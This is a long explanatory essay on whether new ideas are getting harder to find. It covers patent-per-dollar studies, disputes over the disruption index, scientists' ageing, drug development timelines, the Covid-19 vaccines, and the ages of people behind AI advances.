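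None of these results shows that the lag between invention and introduction has grown. Chip density doubled about every two years throughout the period, although each doubling needed 18 times as many person-years of research at the end as at the beginning. The drug figures don't measure the lag either, because a company that spends twice as much per approved drug may have more failed projects or more expensive trials without taking longer to develop each drug. Only data on development times can show whether drugs now take longer.

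## Are new ideas scarcer when they are counted directly?

Because research effort rose and growth did not, Bloom and colleagues inferred, without counting ideas directly, that research had become less productive. But growth could also have failed to rise because companies grew less from the ideas they had. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separately estimated how many patents companies get from their research and how much faster companies grow when they get more patents.

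### Patents per research dollar

Fort and colleagues linked American patents to Census Bureau records on all private employers outside farming. The resulting panel runs from 1977 to 2021 and includes small companies and those not listed on the stock market. They matched 92 percent of the records of American patent owners. The patent office takes 2.6 years on average to grant a patent, and sometimes more than five, so the analysis stops with applications from 2016.

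The panel reproduces the original puzzle. Research spending nearly tripled after inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But by the 2010s, companies received about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar as in the late 1970s.

To allow for quality, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents and the citations each patent received from other companies within five years. A breakthrough patent's text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The top 5 percent of all patents since 1836 on this measure qualify, including those for the telephone and the typewriter. Both series stop in 2011 because they depend on later patents. Citations per research dollar rose, then levelled off in the last decade of the series. Breakthroughs per dollar surged around the internet boom and then collapsed, but ended above their starting level.

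The result depends on which companies are included. Listed companies produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. Their share of American patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers' share fell from more than 70 percent to 30 percent, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73 to 12 percent. Studies limited to manufacturers or listed companies therefore leave out much of recent invention.

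However, the figure of 1.5 covers only companies in the government's research surveys. Until 1992, these surveys sampled only manufacturers known to do research, and afterwards they sampled much more widely. Part of the increase may come from this change rather than from companies getting more out of their research.

Fort and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its accumulated research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents. From 2012 to 2016, it could expect about 39 percent more, though its patents per dollar would still have fallen by about 30 percent.

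They then tested whether companies' average number of patents fell over time after allowing for how much research the companies did. They used 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and group of companies, and found a clear, lasting decline in only two. But one of those two combines simple patent counts with research spending, the most natural pairing.

### More ideas per researcher, but less growth

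Even if patents measured ideas perfectly, a rise in patents per researcher would not contradict Bloom and colleagues, because they define research productivity in terms of percentage growth. Suppose the world has 1,000 ideas and 10 researchers find 10 new ones each per year, so the stock of ideas grows by 10 percent. Later the stock has reached 2,000, and the 10 researchers find 15 ideas each. Those 150 new ideas add only 7.5 percent to the stock, so research productivity has fallen by a quarter even though each researcher finds more ideas.

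By their definition, research productivity falls whenever the stock of ideas grows by a larger percentage than the number of new ideas per researcher. Patents per dollar rose by about 50 percent, but the total stock of patents very probably grew by more than that in the four decades after 1977. If so, research productivity still fell.

Fort and colleagues accept that their estimates predict more new patents from more research, but not faster growth in the stock of patents. They find that the stock grew faster over the period, but research spending nearly tripled, so the growth rate would have had to nearly triple to keep pace.

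The disagreement is therefore partly about the benchmark. DeLong, for example, asks whether we should expect constant percentage growth. The patent data are good evidence against the claim that a research dollar now yields fewer ideas, but much weaker evidence against the claim that steady percentage growth takes more and more research.

### Three figures from the first version

The magazine Asterisk based its case against Bloom and colleagues partly on three figures from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), the first version of the study. One is that patents per research dollar have risen by 50 percent since 1977, which matches the 2026 version except for listed companies.

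The second claim, that companies produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977, more likely describes the peak of a boom than a lasting improvement. Fort and colleagues describe a surge between 1987 and 1992, followed by a fall to about the 1987 level by 2002.

The third is that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen. The 2025 version estimated this value from the movement in a company's share price on the day it received a patent. By this measure, total patent value became less responsive to research. In the late 1970s, 10 percent more accumulated research spending went with almost 3 percent more patent value, but by the 2010s it went with no increase. After allowing for research, however, the value of companies' patents rose over time.

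Asterisk interprets the third figure as a sign that markets reward good ideas less than they used to. But the weaker response to research could equally mean that extra research now yields less valuable ideas, which would support Bloom and colleagues. None of the main results in the 2026 version are based on share prices.

### Is a patent of 1980 equal to a patent of 2020?

Companies choose which inventions to patent and which to keep secret, and some take out clusters of patents to keep competitors away. If companies split each invention into more patents, or if the patent office became more lenient, patents per research dollar would rise without any improvement in research. American patenting grew sharply starting in the 1980s and again after the 2008 recession, and changes in law or strategy could have contributed to both increases.

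Fort and colleagues compare companies with themselves and estimate a separate average for each five-year period to account for changes that affect all companies equally. The simple ratio of patents to spending does not account for these changes. Citations are also an imperfect remedy. The 2025 version mentions research finding that patents have become less similar to the patents they cite, and that a small number of patents now make most of the citations. The breakthrough measure avoids this problem because it compares the patents' texts.

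Fort and colleagues also argue that if patents had become worse, their link with company growth should have weakened, and it did not. This test is reasonable, but it could miss a gradual decline. Suppose every company comes to file two patents for each invention. Once all the patents in its portfolio have been filed this way, 10 percent more patents again means 10 percent more inventions, and the link with growth looks as strong as before.

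Quality can also distort the count in the other direction. In *Patent Quality and Research Productivity*, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2004) studied American manufacturers from 1980 to 1993, when patents per research dollar were falling. Companies with better patents tended to have fewer patents relative to their research. A falling count may therefore partly reflect better patents.

The rise in patents per dollar also seems to conflict with Benjamin Jones's report that patents per American research worker fell by about half after 1975. The most likely reason for the difference is which companies are counted, because Fort and colleagues also find a decline when they look only at listed companies. The inflation adjustment doesn't explain it, because Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages, which should have made their ratio look worse. The period doesn't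 explain it either, since their ratio rose during the 1980s and 1990s.

### From patents to growth

The second half of the study relates patents to growth in sales per worker. From 1977 to 1982, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. This is a correlation, and a company growing for other reasons may also file more patents. But it gives no sign that companies benefit less from their own ideas than before.

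The next table covers the total sales of patenting companies, adjusted for changes in the number of employees. All figures are in percentage points over the whole period, after inflation. The last column combines the effects of general economic conditions, company size and company age.

| Period | Sales growth | Predicted by patents | Predicted by employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
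| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 1977–2017 | 70 | 19 | 26 | 25 |

Patents predict 1 to 4 points of growth in every period, and about a quarter of the total. The last column turns negative after 2007. (The jump in 1987 to 1992 is partly artificial, because the Census Bureau's sales data first included finance, insurance and real estate in 1992.)

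This decline is the basis for the title's claim that growth is getting harder to find, but its size depends on the starting point. Growth in sales per worker, after allowing for patents, rose until the early 1990s and then fell, ending close to its late-1970s level.

The last column also includes companies' gains from other companies' ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that these gains may have shrunk, perhaps because companies have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions. The gains could also have shrunk because new ideas are less useful to anyone except their owners. In that case the economy gets less from each idea, which could fairly be called a decline in ideas. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

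Some of the missing growth may be abroad, because the study counts only sales by companies' American establishments. Many companies now design products in the United States and have them made elsewhere.

### Does weaker competition explain the gap?

Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets that no longer favour the most productive companies. Suppose two companies of equal size have productivities of 100 and 150, for an average of 125. If the more productive company's market share rises from 50 to 60 percent, the average rises to 130 without any new invention. When more productive companies stop gaining market share, the economy loses this source of growth.

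Asterisk cites two studies as evidence that this has happened in the United States. Decker and colleagues found that individual companies' productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates studied a related decline in the entry and growth of new competitors, and attributed most of it to lagging companies failing to catch up with the leaders.

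The patent data fit this account loosely. Companies with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70 percent of breakthroughs in the late 1970s, 59 percent in the 1990s and about 70 percent again in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues think large companies may have used their position to hold back competitors, but they don't test this. Large companies may simply have become better at inventing.

Weaker competition could explain part of the slow growth of recent decades, but probably not the whole fall in research productivity. For the American economy, that fall began in the 1930s, long before the changes that Asterisk describes. Asterisk points out that crop yields can stagnate if farmers don't buy improved seeds. But research productivity also fell in chipmaking, where it is measured by the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip, which doesn't depend on which company wins customers.

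Lagging companies could also fail to catch up because they have more to learn. If so, weaker competition would be partly a result of the burden of knowledge rather than an alternative explanation.

### Do new ideas still replace old ones?

The disruption index, which Wu and colleagues used to compare small and large teams, offers another way to assess ideas directly. A new paper's score depends on how many later papers cite only that paper, how many cite both it and its references, and how many cite only its references:

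disruption = (only the paper − both) ÷ (only the paper + both + only its references)

Suppose that of five later papers, three cite only the new paper, one cites both it and one of its references, and one cites only a reference. The score is (3 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.4. If the first three had also cited a reference, the score would be (0 − 4) ÷ 5, or −0.8. Scores range from −1 to 1.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that average disruption had been falling in papers since 1945 and in patents since 1980. They also found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed about the same. The average fell because the number of less disruptive ones grew.

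The stable number of highly disruptive papers makes it harder to argue that science is running out of breakthroughs. But far more people do research now than in 1945, so each of these papers takes more research than it used to. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern for chips.

### Missing reference lists

Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline came from faulty data. Suppose the database were missing the reference list of the paper in the example. It would still record the four later papers that cite the paper, but it could not record any that cite its references, so the score would be 4 ÷ 4, or 1. If databases lack the references of old papers more often than those of new ones, average disruption will appear to fall. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers that had no references in their database and found that 93 did have some.

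Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this was mainly a problem with the critics' database, which had about three times as many works without references as the original study's data. These works included many editorials and obituaries, 456 "For Dummies" guides and several Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers the critics checked, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the database used for the original results on papers, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

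Works without references can't explain the whole decline, because it remains after the critics' own statistical model allows for them. In that model, disruption falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

Park and colleagues note that the fall for papers is about as large as the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. This comparison makes the decline sound enormous, but it also means that Nobel-winning work scores less than 0.1 above ordinary work on an index that spans 2 points.

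A second objection is that reference lists have grown longer, which can lower scores by itself, as Huang and Xie argued in the dispute over large teams. The critics shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper made and received, and average disruption fell in the shuffled data too. Park and colleagues replied that this should happen, because shuffling preserves the number of later papers that cite only a paper's references. When they left those papers out of the formula, disruption still fell in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. This is good evidence that the decline reflects a change in how scientists cite one another, not only the growth of the literature.

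### What a high score means

Citation habits can change without a change in innovation. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, found that about 74 percent of the citations that raise a paper's disruption score come from papers that cite neither its references nor later work that builds on it. This often happens when researchers use a paper's contribution as a tool. A biologist who cites a statistics program usually has no reason to cite the theory behind it, but the program hasn't displaced that theory.

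Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has not declined but has moved from within fields to between them. The average share of a paper's citations that are isolated in this way rose from 22 percent in 1991 to 38 percent in 2024. For innovation within fields, they measured how often later papers cite a work together with research that builds on it, the way they would cite the foundation of a field. This measure identifies Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index does, and it fell by more than half between 1950 and 1990.

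In *Innovation by Displacement*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) defend the index. After interviewing scientists about breakthroughs and analysing 41 million papers, they concluded that breakthroughs replace dominant ideas instead of merely combining ideas in new ways. Their example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Its seven references were all standard works of mathematics and logic, so a measure of unusual combinations would have rated it as conventional.

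Li and colleagues also find that papers on methods are more disruptive than papers on theory. They take this to mean that methods more often drive breakthroughs. But Fang and Evans's results suggest that people may simply cite methods papers in isolation because they use the methods as tools.

### Do older scientists hold on to old ideas?

An ageing workforce could make science less disruptive even if newcomers had no more to learn. Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this in the journal Science, using data on 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. The scientists' chance of writing a paper in the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply over their careers in every field studied.

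Cui and colleagues' results don't show whether starting a career later makes scientists less disruptive, although losing early years seems more harmful in light of them. They measured age from a scientist's first publication, so someone who starts at 31 counts as just as young as someone who starts at 23.

*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds that innovation declines with age among scientists who stay in one specialty, but not among those who keep moving into new fields. This suggests that narrow expertise could contribute to the decline, as the burden-of-knowledge theory would predict. However, the scientists who keep changing fields may have been more inventive to begin with.

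Cui and colleagues also studied the end of mandatory retirement for American academics in 1994 and concluded that it caused American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that the difference was small, about 0.3 years, and statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. In the same data, the two countries had begun to diverge around 1989, before the law changed. In the Web of Science from 1995 to 2024, cited work was 10 years old in the United States and 9.9 in Britain.

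Larrègue and Gingras reject the index as a measure of innovation. A paper with only three relevant later papers can score (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33, without being a scientific revolution. They also used Cui and colleagues' data to rank countries by the share of papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5 percent and Nigeria second with 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent, even though scientists in all three countries had careers of about the same length.

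They suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems may cite differently, for example by citing local work instead of internationally known papers. Missing references could also contribute, because OpenAlex, the database Cui and colleagues used, leaves out references to works it doesn't cover. If it covers local journals poorly, papers that cite them will have incomplete reference lists and tend to score too high.

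The ranking is a strong argument against using the index to compare countries, whose databases and citation habits differ, but a weaker one against using it to compare periods within one well-kept database. Even there, the index measures whether scientists stop citing older work, which they can do without having found a better idea.

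## Does development take longer in science-heavy fields?

An advance can require more research without taking more calendar time, so a longer lag between invention and introduction needs separate evidence. The burden-of-knowledge model makes no prediction about this lag, because innovators in the model carry out each idea as soon as they have it.

The time between an inventor's successive patent applications may indicate how long development takes. Jones found no decisive trend in it. The gap shortened in most fields, but the overall average rose slightly, partly because inventors switched to slower fields and partly because the gap lengthened in organic compounds, drugs and biotechnology. These fields are all related to the pharmaceutical industry and carried a lot of weight in the average.

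This measure misses the slowest work because Jones counted only pairs of applications less than three years apart, so as to treat early and late years alike. About a fifth of the people who patented in 1975 and again before 2000 took longer than three years.

Records are much better for drugs. American companies must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people and get its approval before selling it, so both dates are on file.

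### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The table shows the usual stages of drug development and two estimates of their length in years. A target is the molecule in the body, often a protein, that a drug acts on.

| Stage | What happens | Large companies, 2010 model | Drugs in 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target | 4.5 | – |
| Preclinical testing | Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | – |
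| Phase I | Trials in a few people, usually healthy, to find a safe dose | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Trials in a larger group of patients | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | Trials in a still larger group, to prove that the drug works | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Review | The regulator examines the results | 1.5 | 1.3 |

*Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* quotes an estimate of 8 years from first trial to approval, taken from a model by Paul and colleagues. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years. The two estimates come from different methods, so we can't treat the difference as an increase over time.

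### The rise from the 1960s to the 1990s

Measuring a trend requires figures from a single source. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, has tracked new drugs for decades. The table shows its average development times, in years, for drugs that companies discovered themselves, as reproduced in Dickson and Gagnon (2004). The column for time before human trials is the total minus the other two stages.

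| Decade | Synthesis to human trials | Human trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 1970s | 4.3 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| 1980s | 5.3 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 13.8 |
| 1990s | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 12.8 |

The lag from synthesis to approval grew by about 60 percent in three decades, contrary to the popular account. If we include drugs that companies licensed from others, the lag grew more, from 8.1 to 15.0 years, and was still rising in the 1990s.

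Dickson and Gagnon attribute much of the increase to longer trials, which account for 2.5 of the 4.9 extra years. But the time before trials grew almost as much, by 2.2 years. The split is also uncertain, because the trial stage is counted from when a company files an application that the government has required only since 1963. A drug approved in 1966 could show at most about three years of trials, even if doctors had been testing it since the 1950s. This problem doesn't affect the total development times.

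### Little clear change since the 1990s

More recent figures show no comparable rise. The averages in the table imply that trials and review together took 8.5 years in the 1980s and 7.8 in the 1990s. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) examined 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from first human trial to approval was 8.3 years and stayed stable over the period.

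*Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reviews several studies that disagree about the trend in drug development times. Reichert found that trials lengthened from about 50 months in the 1970s to a peak of 92.5 months in 1994–95, then shortened to 63 months by 2000–01. Keyhani and colleagues found no increase among 168 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002.

The time before human trials seems to have shortened. Kimmitt and Vieira report estimates by DiMasi and colleagues that it averages 31 months, compared with 52 in an earlier study. The same estimates give 97 months for trials and review, so the total is about 10.7 years, roughly two years less than the Tufts average for the 1990s.

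Regulators also became much faster. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies fees, to 9.9 months after 2012. But trials lengthened, so patients did not get new drugs correspondingly sooner. By 2005–07 a review took 1.1 years on average, yet trials and review together still took around eight years, as Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009) reports from the Tufts data.

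ACRP's *Slower Clinical Trial Timelines Hinder Drug Approval Process* (2020) describes a later Tufts study in which trials lengthened by nearly seven months between 2008–13 and 2014–18, while approval times fell by nearly two months, so the combined time rose by 4.8 months. Brown and colleagues found no increase over roughly the same years, perhaps because they used medians, which a few very slow drugs hardly affect. Even an increase of five months is small compared with the differences between drugs, some of which take more than 20 years to develop.

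The latest figures come from the IQVIA Institute, which belongs to a company that runs clinical trials and sells services to speed them up. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that the time from the start of phase I to approval broadly increased from 2015, reaching 10.1 years in 2022. It then fell to 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, but rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

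These yearly changes are not very informative because revisions can be nearly as large. The institute's 2025 edition put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years instead of 8.9. Still, there is no sign that development has become faster. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the average time to enrol patients in a trial rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, finds that drugs from small companies that use AI pass phase I more often, but finds no effect on overall speed.

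The trend is similar when development time is counted from the first patent instead of the first trial. A study described by Grens in *Drug Approval Timeline Same as 20 Years Ago* found that new drugs took about 12 years to reach patients after being patented, roughly as long as in the late 1990s. Aitken (2024) finds that the time from first patent or first human subject to launch has fluctuated between 11 and 16 years.

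Pharmaceutical Commerce reports another series, which measures the time from discovery to launch. It was 128 months in the late 1990s, 211 months for drugs in the 2008 group and 158 months for those from 2011 to 2015. Because the figure rose sharply and then fell, the apparent trend depends on which periods are compared. There are few new drugs in a single year, so a handful with long histories can change that year's average a great deal.

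### The research before the invention

Most of the time between a scientific discovery and a drug passes before anyone has invented the drug. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. They counted the publications about each drug's target and fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total:

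log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of publications up to year t, L is the limit that N approaches, r sets how quickly the field matures, and t₀ is the midpoint of its growth. The field takes off at the initiation point, where the growth of log N accelerates most, and matures at the established point, where that growth slows most. These points lie 1.32/r years before and after the midpoint, so they are 25 years apart if r is 0.105.

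The median was also 25 years for the 102 drugs whose targets fitted the curve. Companies began trials a median of 28 or 29 years after initiation and won approval after 36. The trials and review took a median of only 8 years. For two hepatitis C drugs, simeprevir and sofosbuvir, the model dates initiation to 1986, between the purification of the virus and the cloning of its genome, so the process took about 25 years.

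The same method gives an even longer average for cancer drugs that act on a known target or are biological molecules. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) reports that their first approvals came an average of 44 years after initiation.

We can't tell from these figures whether the wait has grown without similar measurements of older drugs. McNamee and colleagues mention two studies that allow a rough comparison. Cockburn and Henderson found an average of 25 years from the key enabling discovery to the market for 21 important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992. Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years for first-of-their-kind drugs approved between 1999 and 2013. The starting points in Eder's study came an average of 12 years later than the initiation points in McNamee's model, which explains most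 of the gap between 22 and 36 years.

The two studies choose drugs differently, and one uses an average and the other a median, so the drop from 25 to 22 means little. The comparison doesn't support the idea that science now reaches patients in a few years, or the idea that it takes much longer than it used to.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced treatments with very highly cited human studies from 1990 to 2004 back to their first descriptions. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* reports that the median delay was 24 years. The 17 years in that title is Balas and Bohen's estimate of the time between original research and its use in practice, which they made by adding up the lengths of stages from separate studies.

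All these studies start from successes. According to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis also found that only a quarter of high-impact basic discoveries with clear medical potential had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. The typical wait is therefore longer for a promising discovery than for one that succeeded, and many discoveries never lead to a treatment.

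### Cost per drug and time per drug

Like the drug figures from Bloom and colleagues, the best-known evidence of declining productivity in drug research concerns cost rather than time. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had fallen about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine years. They called the trend Eroom's law, a reversal of the name in Moore's law. The OECD's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that the tools of drug research became far cheaper in the same decades, with even greater gains in DNA sequencing than in computer chips.

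Development time grew by about 60 percent between the 1960s and the 1990s, far less than cost. Much of the difference comes from failed drug candidates, which add to the cost of each approved drug but not to its development time. In the studies by DiMasi and colleagues that Kimmitt and Vieira review, the share of candidates that went from first trial to approval fell from 21.5 to 11.8 percent. Companies therefore needed 8.5 candidates per approval instead of 4.7, which would nearly double the cost of trials per approved drug even if each trial took as long as before.

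Companies can also save money by abandoning failures sooner, without speeding up successes. Dickson and Gagnon report that companies abandoned failed compounds after an average of 4.7 years when trials began in 1981–83, and 3.3 years when trials began in 1990–92.

Longer development raises the cost of a drug, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while they waited. McNamee and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.4 billion in direct spending per approved drug. Including the lost return brings the total to $2.6 billion, so the lost return makes up almost half of it.

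The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled from the earlier range of 20 to 30 a year. Yet the median development time barely changed in the decade after 2010. The OECD essay attributes the recovery partly to genetics, which made it easier to match drugs to patients with rare diseases. The average new drug therefore has fewer eligible patients, so approvals per dollar overstate the improvement.

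Rare diseases may also have kept development slow. Brown and colleagues estimate that drugs with "orphan" status, which the FDA grants for rare diseases, take 1.5 years longer to develop than others. This may be because patients are hard to find and researchers know little about how these diseases progress. About 40 percent of new drugs have orphan status.

### Why trials take so long

Regulation may have caused the early rise. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove in "adequate and well-controlled" trials that new drugs worked. Earlier law had required only that drugs be safe and accurately labelled. The time spent in trials then doubled within two decades, although the starting figure for the 1960s is probably too low.

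Stricter standards of proof are a poor explanation for any increase in drug development times since 1990. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that standards have softened. The share of approvals based on two main trials fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to 53 percent in 2015–17, but trials did not become shorter overall.

The standard of proof still matters for individual drugs. The FDA can grant accelerated approval when a drug improves an early sign of benefit, such as tumour size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Brown and colleagues estimate that accelerated approval shortens development by 3 years (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Some of the difference may come from the drugs themselves, since a drug with a dramatic effect is more likely to qualify and is also quicker to test.

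Trials have also grown. Dickson and Gagnon cite an increase of about 7.5 percent a year in the number of participants from the 1970s to 2001, a rate that doubles the number about every ten years. But larger trials need not take longer if more hospitals take part. Kimmitt and Vieira summarise a study by Martin in which the median length of phase III trials rose from 33 to 40 months in the decade after 2006, while their median size fell from 408 to 347 participants. Treatment cycles became 23 percent longer within a few years, and adding hospitals cannot shorten them.

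Drug development has also shifted toward chronic diseases, which Dickson and Gagnon consider an important cause of longer trials. Researchers can see within weeks whether an antibiotic cures an infection, but a drug for a chronic condition may take years to show a benefit. Brown and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since antiviral drugs took less time than any other class.

The OECD essay argues that expiring patents help explain this shift. When the patent on a good drug expires, its price often falls to around a tenth, and the drug works as well as ever. A new drug must then beat a treatment that is both effective and cheap. Companies therefore move to diseases without good drugs, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease, where animal tests are bad at predicting what will work in people. According to the essay, this can make research less productive even if new ideas are no harder to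 find.

The essay's argument is about cost, but the higher bar should also make some trials longer. Researchers generally need four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large with the same certainty. A drug that improves slightly on a good treatment therefore needs a much bigger trial than one that is far better than nothing, and enrolling the patients can take years.

Heart disease, which already has many good generic drugs, shows the expected pattern. Applied Clinical Trials reports that trials of heart drugs lengthened by nearly two years between 1999–2004 and 2005–10, then by another 7 percent. Heart drugs' share of American approvals fell from 27 percent in the 1980s to 13 percent in 2010–16. The Tufts economist Joseph DiMasi thinks the share fell partly because companies were reacting to the longer trials, so the higher bar may not be the only reason.

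Harder science could also lengthen development. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs took an average of 11.5 years to get through trials and review if testing began before research on the target had matured, and 8.5 years if it began afterwards. None of the drugs in their model won approval before that research had matured. Cleary, Jackson and Ledley (2020), in *Government as the First Investor in Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, found the same for 232 drugs approved between 2010 and 2019.

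The three-year gap probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting. Drugs that take longer to develop are more likely to be in development on any given date, so they would tend to fall into the group with early starts even if the maturity of the science made no difference. The same bias applies to the laureates whose training the wars interrupted.

Accumulated knowledge can shorten development as well as burden newcomers. For example, the company Vertex's earlier cystic fibrosis drugs each spent more than 2,000 days in clinical development, but elexacaftor, part of its fourth approved treatment, took 1,043. Brown and colleagues credit experience and less uncertainty about what regulators wanted. One company's success is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

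Of these causes, only harder science has much to do with the burden of knowledge, and even there the science may be harder because nobody yet understands the disease. If a drug takes two years to show a benefit, better-trained researchers can't shorten the wait. So the longer lag for drugs counts against the popular account of ever faster innovation, but it adds little support to Jones's theory.

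### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines seem to contradict this. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use that December. Full approval followed in August 2021, about 16 months after the first human trial. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* puts the usual time for drugs against infections and immune disorders at about eight years.

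The companies saved this time without testing fewer people. The main trial of the Pfizer vaccine enrolled more than 40,000 people and had its first results within four months, although phase III vaccine trials usually take around three years. Volunteers were plentiful, and the virus was so common that enough of them caught it for researchers to compare the vaccine and placebo groups quickly. Companies also ran phases in parallel that normally follow one another, and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments reduced the financial risk by ordering doses in advance.

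Much of the usual eight years is therefore spent on waiting that money and urgency can remove. Gaps between trials are the most obvious example, but they account for only part of the waiting. Roland puts them at 17 months in 2024, about 15 percent of the 9.3 years the same edition gives for the whole process. The gaps had reached 32 months in 2022, so the pandemic delayed many other drugs even though it produced the fastest vaccines.

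Developers of other drugs could not fully match this speed. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug can't finish in four months, because the disease progresses too slowly, and few companies would build a factory for a drug that will probably fail.

The science also dated back decades. Researchers had shown by 1990 that messenger RNA injected into a mouse could make its cells produce a chosen protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman described how to modify the RNA so it would not set off a harmful immune reaction. Researchers studying earlier coronaviruses had identified the spike protein as the best target and shown how to hold it in a useful shape.

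The same vaccine therefore took 11 months counting from the genome, 15 years from Karikó and Weissman's discovery, or 30 years from the experiment in mice. Only the 11-month figure fits the popular account, and it measures how quickly companies can turn mature science into a product when nearly everything favours speed. The 30-year figure is close to the lag McNamee and colleagues found for ordinary drugs.

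## Does AI research show the same signs?

AI research may be an exception to the slowdown. Companies release better models every few months. These models are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, an approach that took over the field only after 2012, so a newcomer might have little old knowledge to learn. But AI companies employ far more people and buy far more computing power than they did ten years ago, so each advance could take much more effort than it used to, even though progress is rapid.

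### Young and old contributors

The best-known advances in AI came from people of very different ages and levels of training. In 2012, graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever and their 64-year-old supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought neural networks back into favour. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. One of them, Aidan Gomez, was a 20-year-old intern, and another, Noam Shazeer, was in his early forties. Alec Radford, the lead author of the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, had no doctorate.

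The 2024 Nobel Prizes add four more cases. John Hopfield and Hinton shared the physics prize for work on neural networks that they published in the 1980s, at ages 48 and 37. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They were 44 and about 35 when it succeeded in 2020. The later pair was about three years younger on average, but two pairs are too few to show a trend.

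These examples are not a representative sample, and people remember young prodigies more readily than middle-aged engineers. A proper test would need the ages of everyone behind a long list of advances, like the data Jones collected on Nobel laureates. Large datasets on AI researchers usually record something other than age. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) covers 162,561 researchers who published on AI from 2000 to 2019, but counts their age from their first publication. As in Cui and colleagues' study of ageing scientists, this hides any delay before a career starts.

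Their results do suggest that breadth matters in AI. They tried to predict which junior researchers would become stars, judged by the impact of their work. The best predictors included how many articles the researchers had written and how varied the disciplines in their groups were. The importance of varied disciplines fits Jones's view that specialists need partners from other fields, although promising researchers may simply attract a wider range of partners.

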